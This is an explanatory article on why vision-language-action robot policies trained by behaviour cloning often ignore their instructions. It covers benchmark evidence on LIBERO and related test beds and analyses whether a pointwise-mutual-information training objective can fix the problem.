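# Pointwise mutual information between instructions and actions as a training objective for language-following robot policies

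## Why can a robot trained on demonstrations ignore its instruction?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot actions. Most VLAs start from a pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with text. Developers then train the model on recordings of people steering a robot through everyday manipulation tasks. They hope it keeps enough of its understanding of language to follow people's instructions, including instructions for tasks nobody recorded.

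In practice, many of these policies act mainly on what the cameras show. Given an unusual request in a familiar scene, they often carry out the task they practised there. One proposed remedy changes the training loss to reward actions for carrying information about the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals, a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI). The main example is the method Lian, Yu and colleagues present in *LangForce* (2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper whose first versions called the method BayesianVLA. (BayesVLA is a different method by other authors.) Judging such a remedy requires knowing where the fault comes from and how large it is.

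### What the training loss rewards

VLAs typically learn by behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to give high probability to whatever the human demonstrator did. Write v for the visual observation, ℓ for the language instruction and a for the action. The policy π(a|v,ℓ) is the distribution of actions given both inputs, and training minimises

−E[log π(a|v,ℓ)],

where the average E runs over all recorded triples of image, instruction and action. If the policy gives a demonstrated movement probability 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the sum; at probability 0.9 it adds 0.11. The formula contains no term for how the policy arrives at its probability. Reading the sentence, recognising the room or doing both all count the same if they predict the same movement.

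Robot actions are continuous quantities, such as changes in the position and angle of the gripper, and a policy usually outputs a short run of them at once. Many current VLAs leave this job to a separate network, the action head or action expert, and train it by flow matching:

1. Take the demonstrated run of actions, a₁, and draw random noise of the same shape, a₀.
2. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: aₜ = (1−t)a₀ + t·a₁.
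3. Show the network the mixture, the time, the image and the instruction, and have it predict the direction from noise to action, a₁ − a₀.
4. Penalise the squared error, ‖u(aₜ, t, v, ℓ) − (a₁ − a₀)‖², where u is the network's prediction.

At run time, the head starts from random noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps until it reaches an action. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average direction over all demonstrations that fit the inputs. If the instruction provides no information about the action beyond what the image provides, changing the instruction does not change the best prediction. Flow matching therefore lets a policy ignore language, just as the plain formula does.

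A training set might include a kitchen counter with a can on it and an open drawer underneath. In every recording made at this counter, the robot puts the can in the drawer and pushes the drawer shut. A policy that uses only the camera image predicts these movements as well as one that also uses the instruction, so both get the same loss. They behave differently only when someone at that counter asks for the can to go somewhere else. This reference uses "scene shortcut" to mean doing the task usually done in a scene, regardless of the instruction. Many papers say "vision shortcut" or "visual shortcut", which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines as the use of visual features that correlate with the task as substitutes for the instruction.

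### Recordings that give the task away

The counter is an invented case, but Lian and colleagues argue that most robot datasets resemble it. People collect them in a goal-driven way, where an operator sets up a scene, performs one task there repeatedly, and moves on. When a cabinet is in the picture, the instruction is therefore nearly always "open the cabinet". They formalise the consequence using information theory, as described in the next section.

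The imbalance between images and instructions in the data can also lead a robot to ignore its instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, which introduced BayesVLA, that a demonstration supplies a pair of image and action for every frame but only one sentence. A recording of several hundred frames therefore gives the network hundreds of different images and movements for a single instruction.

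These two diagnoses often appear together, but they describe different faults. Having one sentence per recording does not by itself make the sentence redundant. If ten tasks took place at the same counter, a policy would still need the words to tell them apart, however few distinct sentences the dataset held. Redundancy, in turn, explains only why the two policies have the same loss at the counter. Something else must make training favor the one that ignores language. One possible cause is the lopsided variety of the data. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that token counts may also matter, since a typical VLA receives dozens of language tokens but hundreds or thousands of visual ones. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third cause. An action head normally starts from random weights and learns only from the lopsided robot data, so it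 comes to rely on visual cues, and its noisy gradients then damage the language ability of the pretrained model behind it. All three causes could act together, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Even in a scene that allows many tasks, the arm's motion soon reveals which one is under way. *DeRail* (2026) points out that in ordinary demonstrations, a gripper already close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it. A policy would therefore need the instruction mainly in the opening frames. Pooling many datasets does not clearly help either. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in policies trained on large collections to low diversity within each sub-dataset combined with large differences between sub-datasets.

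### The test beds

Three simulated benchmarks supply most of the evidence.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built a set of 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They meant it for studying how robots learn tasks one after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a standard test. Four suites of ten tasks matter here:

- **LIBERO-Spatial:** the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls stand in the scene, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location.
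- **LIBERO-Object:** each task is to pick up and place a different object.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the goal differs.
- **LIBERO-Long:** ten longer tasks with varied objects and layouts.

SimplerEnv simulates common real-robot set-ups, and *Chain of World* (2026) describes SimplerEnv scores as strongly correlated with real-robot performance. The usual version has a WidowX arm and four tasks: put a spoon on a towel, put a carrot on a plate, stack a green cube on a yellow one, and put an eggplant in a yellow basket. Policies learn from real recordings in the BridgeData V2 and Fractal datasets, so the simulated scenes differ visually from their training data. The version of RoboCasa relevant here has 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated GR1 robot. Six end with an object inside a closed cabinet, drawer or microwave, and the other eighteen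 involve moving an object from one surface or container to another.

Only LIBERO-Goal is designed to pair one scene with several demonstrated tasks. Lian and colleagues note that each scene in the other LIBERO suites goes with a single task, and they describe RoboCasa's training and test scenes as so alike that the image almost determines the action. SimplerEnv's four tasks each have their own objects. Other tasks are usually possible in these scenes, such as picking up the second bowl in LIBERO-Spatial, but the standard test never includes them.

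The LIBERO scenes are also very repetitive. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured where the target object starts in LIBERO-Object. In six of the ten tasks, it starts in the same place in all 50 standard test episodes. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm, and every test position in the ten tasks is within 5 mm of one in the training demonstrations. A policy that only recognises the scene can therefore do well on these tasks. Liu and colleagues found an early hint of this when the small policies they trained did no better with meaningful embeddings of the task descriptions than with embeddings of bare task numbers.

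### Policies trained without any language

Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments to test how well a policy can perform from vision alone. In each, they trained a standard VLA, QwenGR00T (a Qwen3-VL vision-language model with a flow-matching action head), with the instruction masked out. The trained model estimates the vision-only prior p(a|v), the distribution of actions given only the scene.

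On RoboCasa, the policy without language succeeded in about 45% of trials, against 47.8% for the same architecture with language. With 50 trials on each of 24 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the true gap may be close to zero. The gap was much larger on some tasks. Without language, the policy did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). A policy can therefore do about as well on this benchmark overall without instructions, but the similar averages don't show whether the policy that received instructions used them. Two policies can reach similar averages in different ways, and the per-task figures suggest that these two did.

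On LIBERO, success without language fell from 97.8% to 90.2% on Spatial and from 92.0% to 86.0% on Long, and rose slightly on Object, from 98.8% to 99.6%. On Goal it fell from 97.4% to 9.8%, about what a policy would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. Lian and colleagues take the result as confirmation that a policy without language falls back on dataset statistics, which is true almost by construction, since it has nothing else to go on. The 97.4% with language seems at least as informative. A policy cannot do ten different tasks from one starting scene unless it uses the instruction to choose among them, so ordinary behaviour cloning evidently does learn to use language when the data leave no other way to lower the loss.

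In the third experiment, the policy without language trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, whose scenes are real and varied. Its training loss settled at 0.13, against 0.08 with language. Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable and infer that shortcuts exist even in diverse data. But 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, and a flow-matching loss does not translate into success rates in any simple way, so the loss curves alone are weak evidence about behaviour. Lian and colleagues put more weight on their SimplerEnv result, where the policy without language scored near 0%. The features it had learned for choosing an action did not carry over to scenes that looked different.

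This result, too, is evidence about the policy trained without language. The standard QwenGR00T, which trained with instructions, reached 55.2% on the same four tasks. If it had learned to ignore its instructions, it would probably have failed as badly as the vision-only policy. The pilot experiments make a good case that the datasets permit the shortcut, but finding out how much finished policies rely on it requires testing policies that trained with language.

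### Finished policies with the instruction taken away

Fang and colleagues took three publicly released VLAs, all fine-tuned on LIBERO with instructions, and removed the instruction at test time, changing nothing else. The first, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters and predicts actions by direct regression. The second, π0, is a smaller flow-matching model, and the third, π0.5, is its successor, with broader pretraining on robot and other data.

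The *DeRail* experiments replaced every instruction with "remain still", which contradicts the task. An episode still counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task. The table gives success rates in percent, with the QwenGR00T pilot for comparison.

| Policy | Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | trained and tested with language | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
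| QwenGR00T | trained and tested without | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | correct instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | no instruction | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | "remain still" | 58.4 | 96.2 | 9.2 | 77.4 |
| π0 | correct instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | no instruction | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0 | "remain still" | 26.2 | 30.2 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
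| π0.5 | correct instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | no instruction | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | "remain still" | 67.4 | 66.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 |

Without its instruction, OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost exactly like a policy that never had one. π0 loses most of its success on every suite when its instruction is removed, so policies rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Telling π0 or π0.5 to stay still has about the same effect as giving no instruction. *DeRail* found similar behaviour in two world-action models, a related family of instruction-conditioned policies, which kept 46.0% and 58.7% average success under "remain still". When the images were replaced by a uniform colour, no policy averaged above 1.9% success.

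These tests are imperfect measures of the shortcut. When the instruction is empty, doing the obvious task in the scene is a reasonable guess. "Remain still" does conflict with that task, but these policies had never trained on it. *DeRail* partly answers that objection, since OpenVLA-OFT often still failed to stop after extra training on the phrase when the command came partway through a task. The collapse without images is limited evidence, because a robot needs its cameras to find and grasp anything, whatever role language plays in choosing the target. Success rates can also understate the shortcut. Under "remain still" on LIBERO-Object, the robot frequently carried out a recognisable but wrong task, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

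Ide and colleagues supply the main evidence on the other side. They used LIBERO-Goal's shared scene and gave each episode the instruction of a different task from the same suite. Every model they tested completed the newly requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes, and none ever completed the original one. So these policies do respond to language, at least when the training data contain each of the competing tasks in that very scene. (They may still respond in the wrong way, by recalling a memorised movement instead of finding the named object, a different fault that a later section covers.)

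The benchmark's composition matters just as much when the scenes vary. *MESA* (2026) describes a test in which objects and placements change greatly from episode to episode. π0.5 succeeded much less often on this test when it received randomly drawn instructions, and its remaining successes came from cases where it happened to guess the correct task.

### Requests that nobody demonstrated in the scene

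Ordinary LIBERO scores cannot reveal what a policy does when someone asks for a feasible task that no demonstrator performed in that scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF for this purpose (and a remedy that acts at run time, which comes later). It keeps LIBERO's layouts and swaps in counterfactual instructions, meaning feasible instructions for a scene that differ from the one demonstrated there. The benchmark has 50 tasks, with 50 trials each:

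- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) targets objects that were only background in the original task.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) requests a different object from the one demonstrated.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) does the same in longer tasks.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) adds objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning.

The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, even if the robot then fumbles it, and the success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. Fang and colleagues also compute both rates for the original training task, to see how often the policy falls back on it. They call the rates for the requested task "faithful" and those for the training task "biased". A robot can touch both objects in one trial, so the columns below need not add up to 100%. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four suites.

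| Policy | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches original object | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

Low success rates alone don't show that a policy ignores its instruction, because it may lack the skill to complete a task it has no demonstrations of in that scene. The grounding rate is a fairer measure because it only requires the policy to reach for the right object, and even there π0.5 scored 30.8%. The last column is the most direct evidence for the scene shortcut, since π0.5 completed a different task from the one it was given in 60.9% of trials. Results vary a lot between suites. π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of CF-Long trials but only 11.4% of CF-Object trials.

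Fang and colleagues also removed the training-task object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies could evidently do more of these tasks than they had shown, and the familiar object had been drawing them away. Grounding may have risen partly because there was one fewer wrong object to touch, but that would not easily explain why success doubled. The grasp positions for π0.5 also suggest that the familiar object interfered. With an empty instruction they clustered around the training-task object, and with a counterfactual one they spread over both that object and the requested one, so the instruction affected where the arm went but not strongly enough to direct it reliably.

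These results contrast with the near-perfect obedience that Ide and colleagues found in LIBERO-Goal, where every instruction the robot could receive had its own demonstrations in the shared scene. The instructions tested in LIBERO-CF had no demonstrations in their scenes. This difference is crucial because a policy that has learned to use language in one scene may still ignore it in another where it was trained on only one task.

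Fang and colleagues then recreated the imbalance on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In a scene with three identical white cups, the 20 demonstrations were of taking the middle cup. The robot reached for that cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven of ten when told to take the right one. The same ratio of demonstrations caused far fewer errors with three drink cans that differed only in their labels. The robot reached for the Sprite in all ten trials when told to take it, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. So the outcome depends on more than the imbalance in the data. It also seems to depend on how easily the pretrained model can connect the words to something in the picture, which is harder for "left" than for "Sprite".

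## What does pointwise mutual information measure, and when does rewarding it differ from behaviour cloning?

Pointwise mutual information compares how likely an action is given the scene and the instruction with how likely it is given the scene alone. For a single example, it is

log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v).

Suppose a table holds a cup and a bowl, and an expert always picks up the one requested. People request the cup 90% of the time and the bowl 10%. An observer who sees only the table would give a reach for the bowl a probability of 0.1, while one who also hears "pick up the bowl" would give it a probability of 1. The PMI between that instruction and the reach is log(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats (using natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A reach for the cup after "pick up the cup" has a PMI of only log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, because an observer who sees only the table would already give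 it a probability of 0.9.

PMI is zero when the instruction doesn't change the probability of the action, and negative when it makes the action less likely. A policy that ignores its instruction has a PMI of zero for every action, which is one reason to reward higher values.

### Two ways to write the same quantity

Lian and colleagues start from a symmetric definition,

log [ p(a,ℓ|v) / ( p(a|v) · p(ℓ|v) ) ].

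The numerator is the probability of the action and the instruction occurring together in this scene. The denominator is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. The chain rule of probability splits the numerator in either of two ways:

- p(a,ℓ|v) = π(a|v,ℓ) · p(ℓ|v). After cancelling p(ℓ|v), the PMI is log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v), the action ratio.
- p(a,ℓ|v) = p(ℓ|a,v) · p(a|v). After cancelling p(a|v), the PMI is log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v), the instruction ratio.

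The action ratio measures how much the sentence helps predict the movement, and the instruction ratio measures how much the movement helps guess the sentence. At the table, someone who sees the expert reach for the bowl becomes certain that the instruction was "bowl", which had a probability of 0.1 beforehand. The instruction ratio is therefore also log(1/0.1) = 2.303.

The two ratios are equal only if all four distributions come from the same joint distribution. In particular, p(a|v) must equal the average of π(a|v,ℓ) over the instructions people give in that scene. Training the networks separately doesn't guarantee this, so losses built on the two ratios can behave differently.

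### From word pairs to bland replies

The information theorist Robert Fano defined PMI in 1961, calling it "mutual information". In 1989 Church and Hanks applied it to linguistics in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. They counted how often two words occur within a few words of each other in news text and compared the count with what chance would predict. "Doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, while "a" and "doctors" scored 0.95. "Set" followed by "off" scored almost exactly 6 bits, which means the pair was about 64 times as common as chance would predict. The score is unstable when counts are small, so they ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer. Robot data has the same problem, since the rarest instruction has the largest PMI and the fewest recordings to estimate it from.

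Dialogue researchers later ran into a fault that resembles the scene shortcut. Chat models trained by maximum likelihood, the text counterpart of behaviour cloning, kept answering "I don't know" whatever the question. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, put this down partly to how common such replies are in the data. Their remedy borrowed an objective from speech recognition in the 1980s. For a message S, they looked for the reply T with the highest value of

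log p(T|S) − λ log p(T),

where λ controls the penalty on replies that are likely whatever the message. At λ = 1 this is the PMI, in its action form. Bayes' theorem gave them a second version, (1−λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T), which favours replies from which one could guess the message.

The two versions rank replies identically in theory, but their results differed in practice. On Twitter conversations, BLEU (a measure of overlap with human replies) rose from 4.31 to 4.86 with the first version and to 5.22 with the second. On film subtitles, it rose from 1.28 to 1.74 with the first and only to 1.44 with the second. Some of this difference must come from the search procedure, because the first version influenced word choice as the model wrote, while the second only re-ranked finished replies. The subtracted term penalised fluent sentences as well as bland ones, which led to ungrammatical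 replies, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words.

They used the objective only to choose replies, and trained their models in the ordinary way. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, moved mutual information into training, and found that their full method made replies more informative and more varied. But a higher score does not always mean a better reply. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) gives the example of the question "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" The reply ranked highest by mutual information was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night", where the standard model answered "Nothing at all." Repeating the question makes it easy to guess from the answer, but the person asking learns nothing extra. (A robot can likewise move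 in a way that reveals its instruction without carrying it out, as a later section explains.)

### The average PMI and its ceiling

The average PMI over a distribution of examples is the conditional mutual information, I(a;ℓ|v). Entropy, written H, is the average of −log probability and measures how much uncertainty remains. Averaging the two ratios gives

I(a;ℓ|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v).

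Instructions come from a countable set of sentences, so H(ℓ|a,v) cannot be negative, and therefore

I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

The information an action provides about the instruction cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the scene is known. Lian and colleagues use this inequality to explain the scene shortcut, as do Xu and colleagues in the BayesVLA paper. The obedient expert at the table reaches this limit because its movement always identifies the instruction. The values below are in nats.

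| Share of "cup" and "bowl" instructions | PMI of a "cup" example | PMI of a "bowl" example | Average PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.056 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

The expert is equally obedient in every row, and only the mix of requests changes. At 90 to 10, the bowl examples supply about 70% of the average, though they make up only a tenth of the data. The same arithmetic applies to the real-arm experiment described earlier, which had 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two alternatives. If each demonstration is weighted equally, perfect obedience at the start of an episode scores 0.368 nats, about a third of the 1.099 nats it would score with an even mix.

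H(ℓ|v) can overstate how much there is to learn. If people phrase one task in five ways, the variation in wording adds to H(ℓ|v) but doesn't change what the robot should do. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, instead measures the entropy of the task given the starting scene, counting all paraphrases as one task. Its 75 training tasks share six starting scenes. If all 75 are equally common, that entropy is at least 2.5 nats, compared with zero for a dataset with one task per scene.

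### Behaviour cloning already rewards the average PMI

The lowest loss behaviour cloning can reach is H(a|v,ℓ) when the policy is given both the image and the instruction, and H(a|v) when it is given only the image. The difference, I(a;ℓ|v), is the average PMI, so the average PMI is exactly how much using language can lower the behaviour cloning loss. In the 90-to-10 example, the best vision-only policy reaches for the cup 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.325, while a policy that follows the instruction has a loss of zero. At 99 to 1, following the instruction lowers the loss by only 0.056, and with one instruction per scene it doesn't lower the loss at all.

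Xu and colleagues state the consequence as a bound. If H(ℓ|v) is at most some small ε, the best vision-only loss is at most ε above the best loss with language. This shows that the pressure to use language can be weak, and that it disappears when the image determines the task. It doesn't establish their conclusion that training will end with the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler. Using language still lowers the loss by 0.056, and a network with enough training and enough bowl examples should learn to do so.

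All of these entropies describe an ideal predictor, and a real network is more limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces each entropy with the lowest average log loss that a chosen family of models can reach. The drop in that loss when the models receive an extra input is the information they can use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives a practical way to estimate this by training one model with the input and one with a blank in its place, then comparing their losses. Lian and colleagues' pilot experiment used a similar method, comparing training losses with and without language, but flow-matching errors are not log losses, so the gap isn't measured in nats.

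Usable information can exceed I(a;ℓ|v). A perfect observer might work out the task from the kitchen tiles, but a network that struggles to tell kitchens apart still benefits from the instruction. This matters even for LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, because hardly any two recorded frames are identical pixel for pixel. A network that memorised every training image would therefore never need the instruction. Policies presumably learn to use language there because they treat nearly identical images alike.

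Now suppose a developer adds PMI to the loss as a reward with weight β:

−E[log π(a|v,ℓ)] − β·E[log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v)].

If p(a|v) comes from a frozen model and the actions come from the demonstrations, the average of log p(a|v) is a constant. The whole expression is then

−(1+β)·E[log π(a|v,ℓ)] + constant.

Its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights, is the behaviour-cloning gradient multiplied by 1+β. This factor acts like a higher learning rate, but common optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which cancels most of its effect. If the developer maximises PMI alone, without the imitation term, the gradient is the same as for behaviour cloning.

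The gradient depends only on how the reward changes with the policy, so the larger PMI of a bowl example has no effect on it. Say the policy gives every demonstrated reach a probability of 0.5, and training raises this to 0.9. With the frozen prior from the 90-to-10 table, the PMI of a bowl example rises from 1.609 to 2.197, and the PMI of a cup example rises from −0.588 to 0. Both gain 0.588, which is also the improvement in the plain imitation loss. The same holds for flow matching, with squared errors in place of log probabilities, because the error of a frozen vision-only head is also a constant.

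*Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (2019) proves a closely related result for classifiers. When all labels are equally common, minimising the usual cross-entropy loss has the same solutions as maximising the mutual information between inputs and labels. The fixed distribution of labels corresponds to the frozen prior.

### What makes a PMI reward different

Adding a PMI term changes what a policy learns only if the set-up breaks one of these conditions. This can happen in five main ways.

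If the vision-only prior receives gradients from the PMI term, training can raise the score by making the prior worse. Cutting p(a|v) for a demonstrated action from 0.9 to 0.09 adds 2.303 nats to the score without necessarily changing what the robot does. Developers can block those gradients, but if they change nothing else, the objective reduces to behaviour cloning. Training the prior on its own imitation loss can still affect the policy if the two share layers, because it changes those layers.

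When the actions come from the policy instead of the demonstrations, the average PMI describes the policy's own behaviour, and training can increase it by changing which actions the policy takes. Zhang and colleagues did this with text. Their model generates a reply, and a second network predicts the original message from it. The reward is the log probability that the second network assigns to the correct message, and its average, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the mutual information. They used reinforcement learning to make high-reward replies more likely, and added a small amount of ordinary likelihood training to keep the process stable.

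Negative instructions also change the gradient. Behaviour cloning evaluates the policy only on the instruction that went with the recording. The contrastive losses covered later also pair the recording with a wrong, or negative, instruction and lower the probability of the demonstrated action under it.

Training can also give some examples more weight than others. If the weights are proportional to PMI and cup examples outnumber bowl examples 90 to 10, each bowl example counts about 22 times as much as a cup example. If the weights depend only on the scene and the instruction, the optimum stays the same for a sufficiently flexible policy, and the weighting mainly speeds up learning on rare instructions. Weights that also depend on the action change the optimal policy. Suppose an expert hears "cup" and "bowl" equally often and obeys 90% of the time. The probability ratio inside the PMI is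 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for obedient examples and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rest. Weighting each example by this ratio makes the best policy obey 98.8% of the time.

Finally, a loss can use the instruction ratio, which requires training a network to predict the instruction from the scene and the action. When the actions come from demonstrations, the policy's output is not an input to that prediction, so the gradient reaches the policy only through features it shares with the network. LangForce bases its loss on this form but replaces the action with learned features, as the next section describes.

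### A policy more obedient than its teacher

A worked example shows what a PMI reward can gain when it does differ. Keep the two equally frequent instructions and the expert who obeys 90% of the time, and let x be the probability that the policy obeys. Behaviour cloning maximises

0.9 log x + 0.1 log(1−x),

which peaks at x = 0.9. It copies the expert's lapses as faithfully as the expert's obedience.

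The policy reaches for each object half the time overall, so p(a|v) is 0.5 for both. Its own mutual information is then

log 2 + x log x + (1−x) log(1−x),

which is zero at x = 0.5 and rises to 0.693 at x = 1. Adding 0.5 times this quantity to the objective and setting the derivative to zero gives

0.9/x − 0.1/(1−x) + 0.5 log(x/(1−x)) = 0.

The solution is x ≈ 0.96. The table shows how the optimum changes with the bonus weight. Its last two columns are in nats.

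| Weight of the bonus | Optimal obedience | Imitation loss | Policy's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.918 | 0.327 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | 0.359 | 0.527 |
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.405 | 0.591 |

With a weight of 0.5, the policy disobeys in 4% of cases instead of 10%. This is an improvement if the expert's disobedience came from operator slips or labelling mistakes, because the policy now reproduces fewer errors. But the expert may have had a good reason, such as taking the bowl because the cup had a crack that the cameras could not show, and then the policy has become less likely to make a sensible choice. In both cases, its imitation loss is higher than it needs to be because it no longer matches the demonstrations.

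Real movements vary in many more ways than which of two objects the robot chooses, and a mutual-information bonus favours whichever variations are distinctive. If both tasks usually begin by lifting the arm straight up, the lift has a PMI of zero, and the bonus shifts probability toward the rarer demonstrations that immediately veer to one side. Li and colleagues had to suppress ungrammatical replies that arose in a similar way, from a penalty on everything the outputs have in common.

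If the expert always obeys, the optimum is x = 1 with or without the bonus, which can only affect how quickly or reliably training gets there. A policy that takes the wrong object 96% of the time has the same mutual information as one that takes the right object 96% of the time, so only the imitation term favours the right one. And if a scene comes with a single instruction, mutual information over the training instructions is zero for any policy, so the bonus has no effect.

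### Can a PMI term get past the entropy limit?

That last case matters most for robot data, and it conflicts with Lian and colleagues' motivation for their method. They argue that when people record one task per scene, H(ℓ|v) is close to zero, so I(a;ℓ|v) must vanish. In their view, standard imitation learning cannot solve this problem, but a loss that explicitly maximises PMI can.

The inequality I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v) doesn't support the second step. On the training distribution, it holds for every policy and every training loss, since neither changes how often each instruction occurs with each scene. If each scene has only one instruction, p(ℓ|v) and p(ℓ|a,v) are both 1 for every action, so the PMI, log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v), is always 0. An exactly computed PMI term is then constant, so its gradient is zero.

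Lian and colleagues also report a measurement that appears to show their method, LangForce, preserving H(ℓ|v), but H(ℓ|v) is a property of the dataset and is the same for LangForce and the baseline. They had both trained models predict the instruction from the image on over 40,000 samples from LIBERO-Goal. The baseline's average loss was 8.51 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), and LangForce's was 9.47, which they read as healthy uncertainty about the task. Losses this high mostly reflect how badly both models predict text from these images, and LangForce does worse. A predictor that knew the ten possible instructions and chose evenly among them would have a loss of 2.303 nats for the whole sentence.

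Nor does zero mutual information mean that a policy ignores its instruction. The obedient expert in the bottom row of the first table has an average PMI of zero, and so does a policy that never reads a word. π0 appears to use its instruction even in such scenes, since it lost most of its success on LIBERO-Object without one. (A blank instruction is unusual input in itself, which may account for part of the drop.)

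As in the earlier kitchen counter example, we can tell whether a policy reads its instruction only by giving it a new request. How it responds depends on everything else that shaped the network, including its architecture and what it learned before training on robot data. If a pretrained model already connects the word "Sprite" with the right can, it could follow a request for Sprite with few or no demonstrations, as long as robot training preserves that connection. *APT*, by Xu and colleagues, combines the entropy argument with an explanation based on the untrained action head.

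An extra loss term might help here even though its ideal value is constant. A real network's estimates of p(ℓ|v) and p(ℓ|a,v) are never exact, and while they differ, the term still produces gradients. These gradients could help keep information about the instruction in the features that the action head uses. A PMI term could plausibly improve behaviour on new instructions in this way, but this is a claim about how networks learn that only experiments can confirm.

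Other methods can also make a policy rely more on language. The most direct is to record several tasks in each scene, which raises H(ℓ|v) itself. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental long-term solution and present their loss as a way to get more from existing data.

Another is to limit what the policy can see. In the BayesVLA paper, Xu and colleagues state that replacing the image v with a learned summary f(v) can only reduce the information that language adds:

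I(a;ℓ|f(v)) ≤ I(a;ℓ|v).

They derive this from the data processing inequality, which guarantees that a summary of the image contains no more information about the action than the image does. The step is invalid because the theorem doesn't limit what a second input can add. For example, two kitchens might both contain a cup and a bowl, but people always ask for the cup in one and the bowl in the other. The full image identifies the kitchen, so language adds no information about the action. If the summary drops the details that distinguish the kitchens, and the two tasks are equally common, language adds 0.693 nats. A policy with coarser vision can therefore gain more from its instruction, although it may also lose details it needs for grasping.

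### Why a few moments carry most of the information

The amount that language can add also changes within a single recording. The probability of a whole movement is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the PMI of the movement is the sum of the PMIs of the steps. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, ten tasks are possible, and H(ℓ|v) is log 10 = 2.303 nats. Once the arm's motion has given the task away, the ceiling for each frame drops, and the PMI of the next movement drops with it. Spread over a recording of 200 frames, 2.303 nats would average about 0.012 nats per frame. (A policy that sees only the current image can draw on the instruction again in every frame until the picture settles the matter, so its total may be somewhat higher.)

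Some tasks have a second decision point. "Put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" start with the same grasp and differ only after the robot has lifted the bowl, so the grasp has little PMI with respect to that choice. Li and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in text, where the first few words largely determine the rest of a reply and the influence of the message fades as the reply gets longer.

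Policies show roughly this pattern. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) estimated how much each input contributed to a policy's behaviour in successive phases of LIBERO episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, language contributed strongly in the early stages, followed by the wrist camera and the robot's sense of its own position. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, where the scene usually shows which task to do, the wrist camera was the prominent early input. The dominant input changed at least once between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks.

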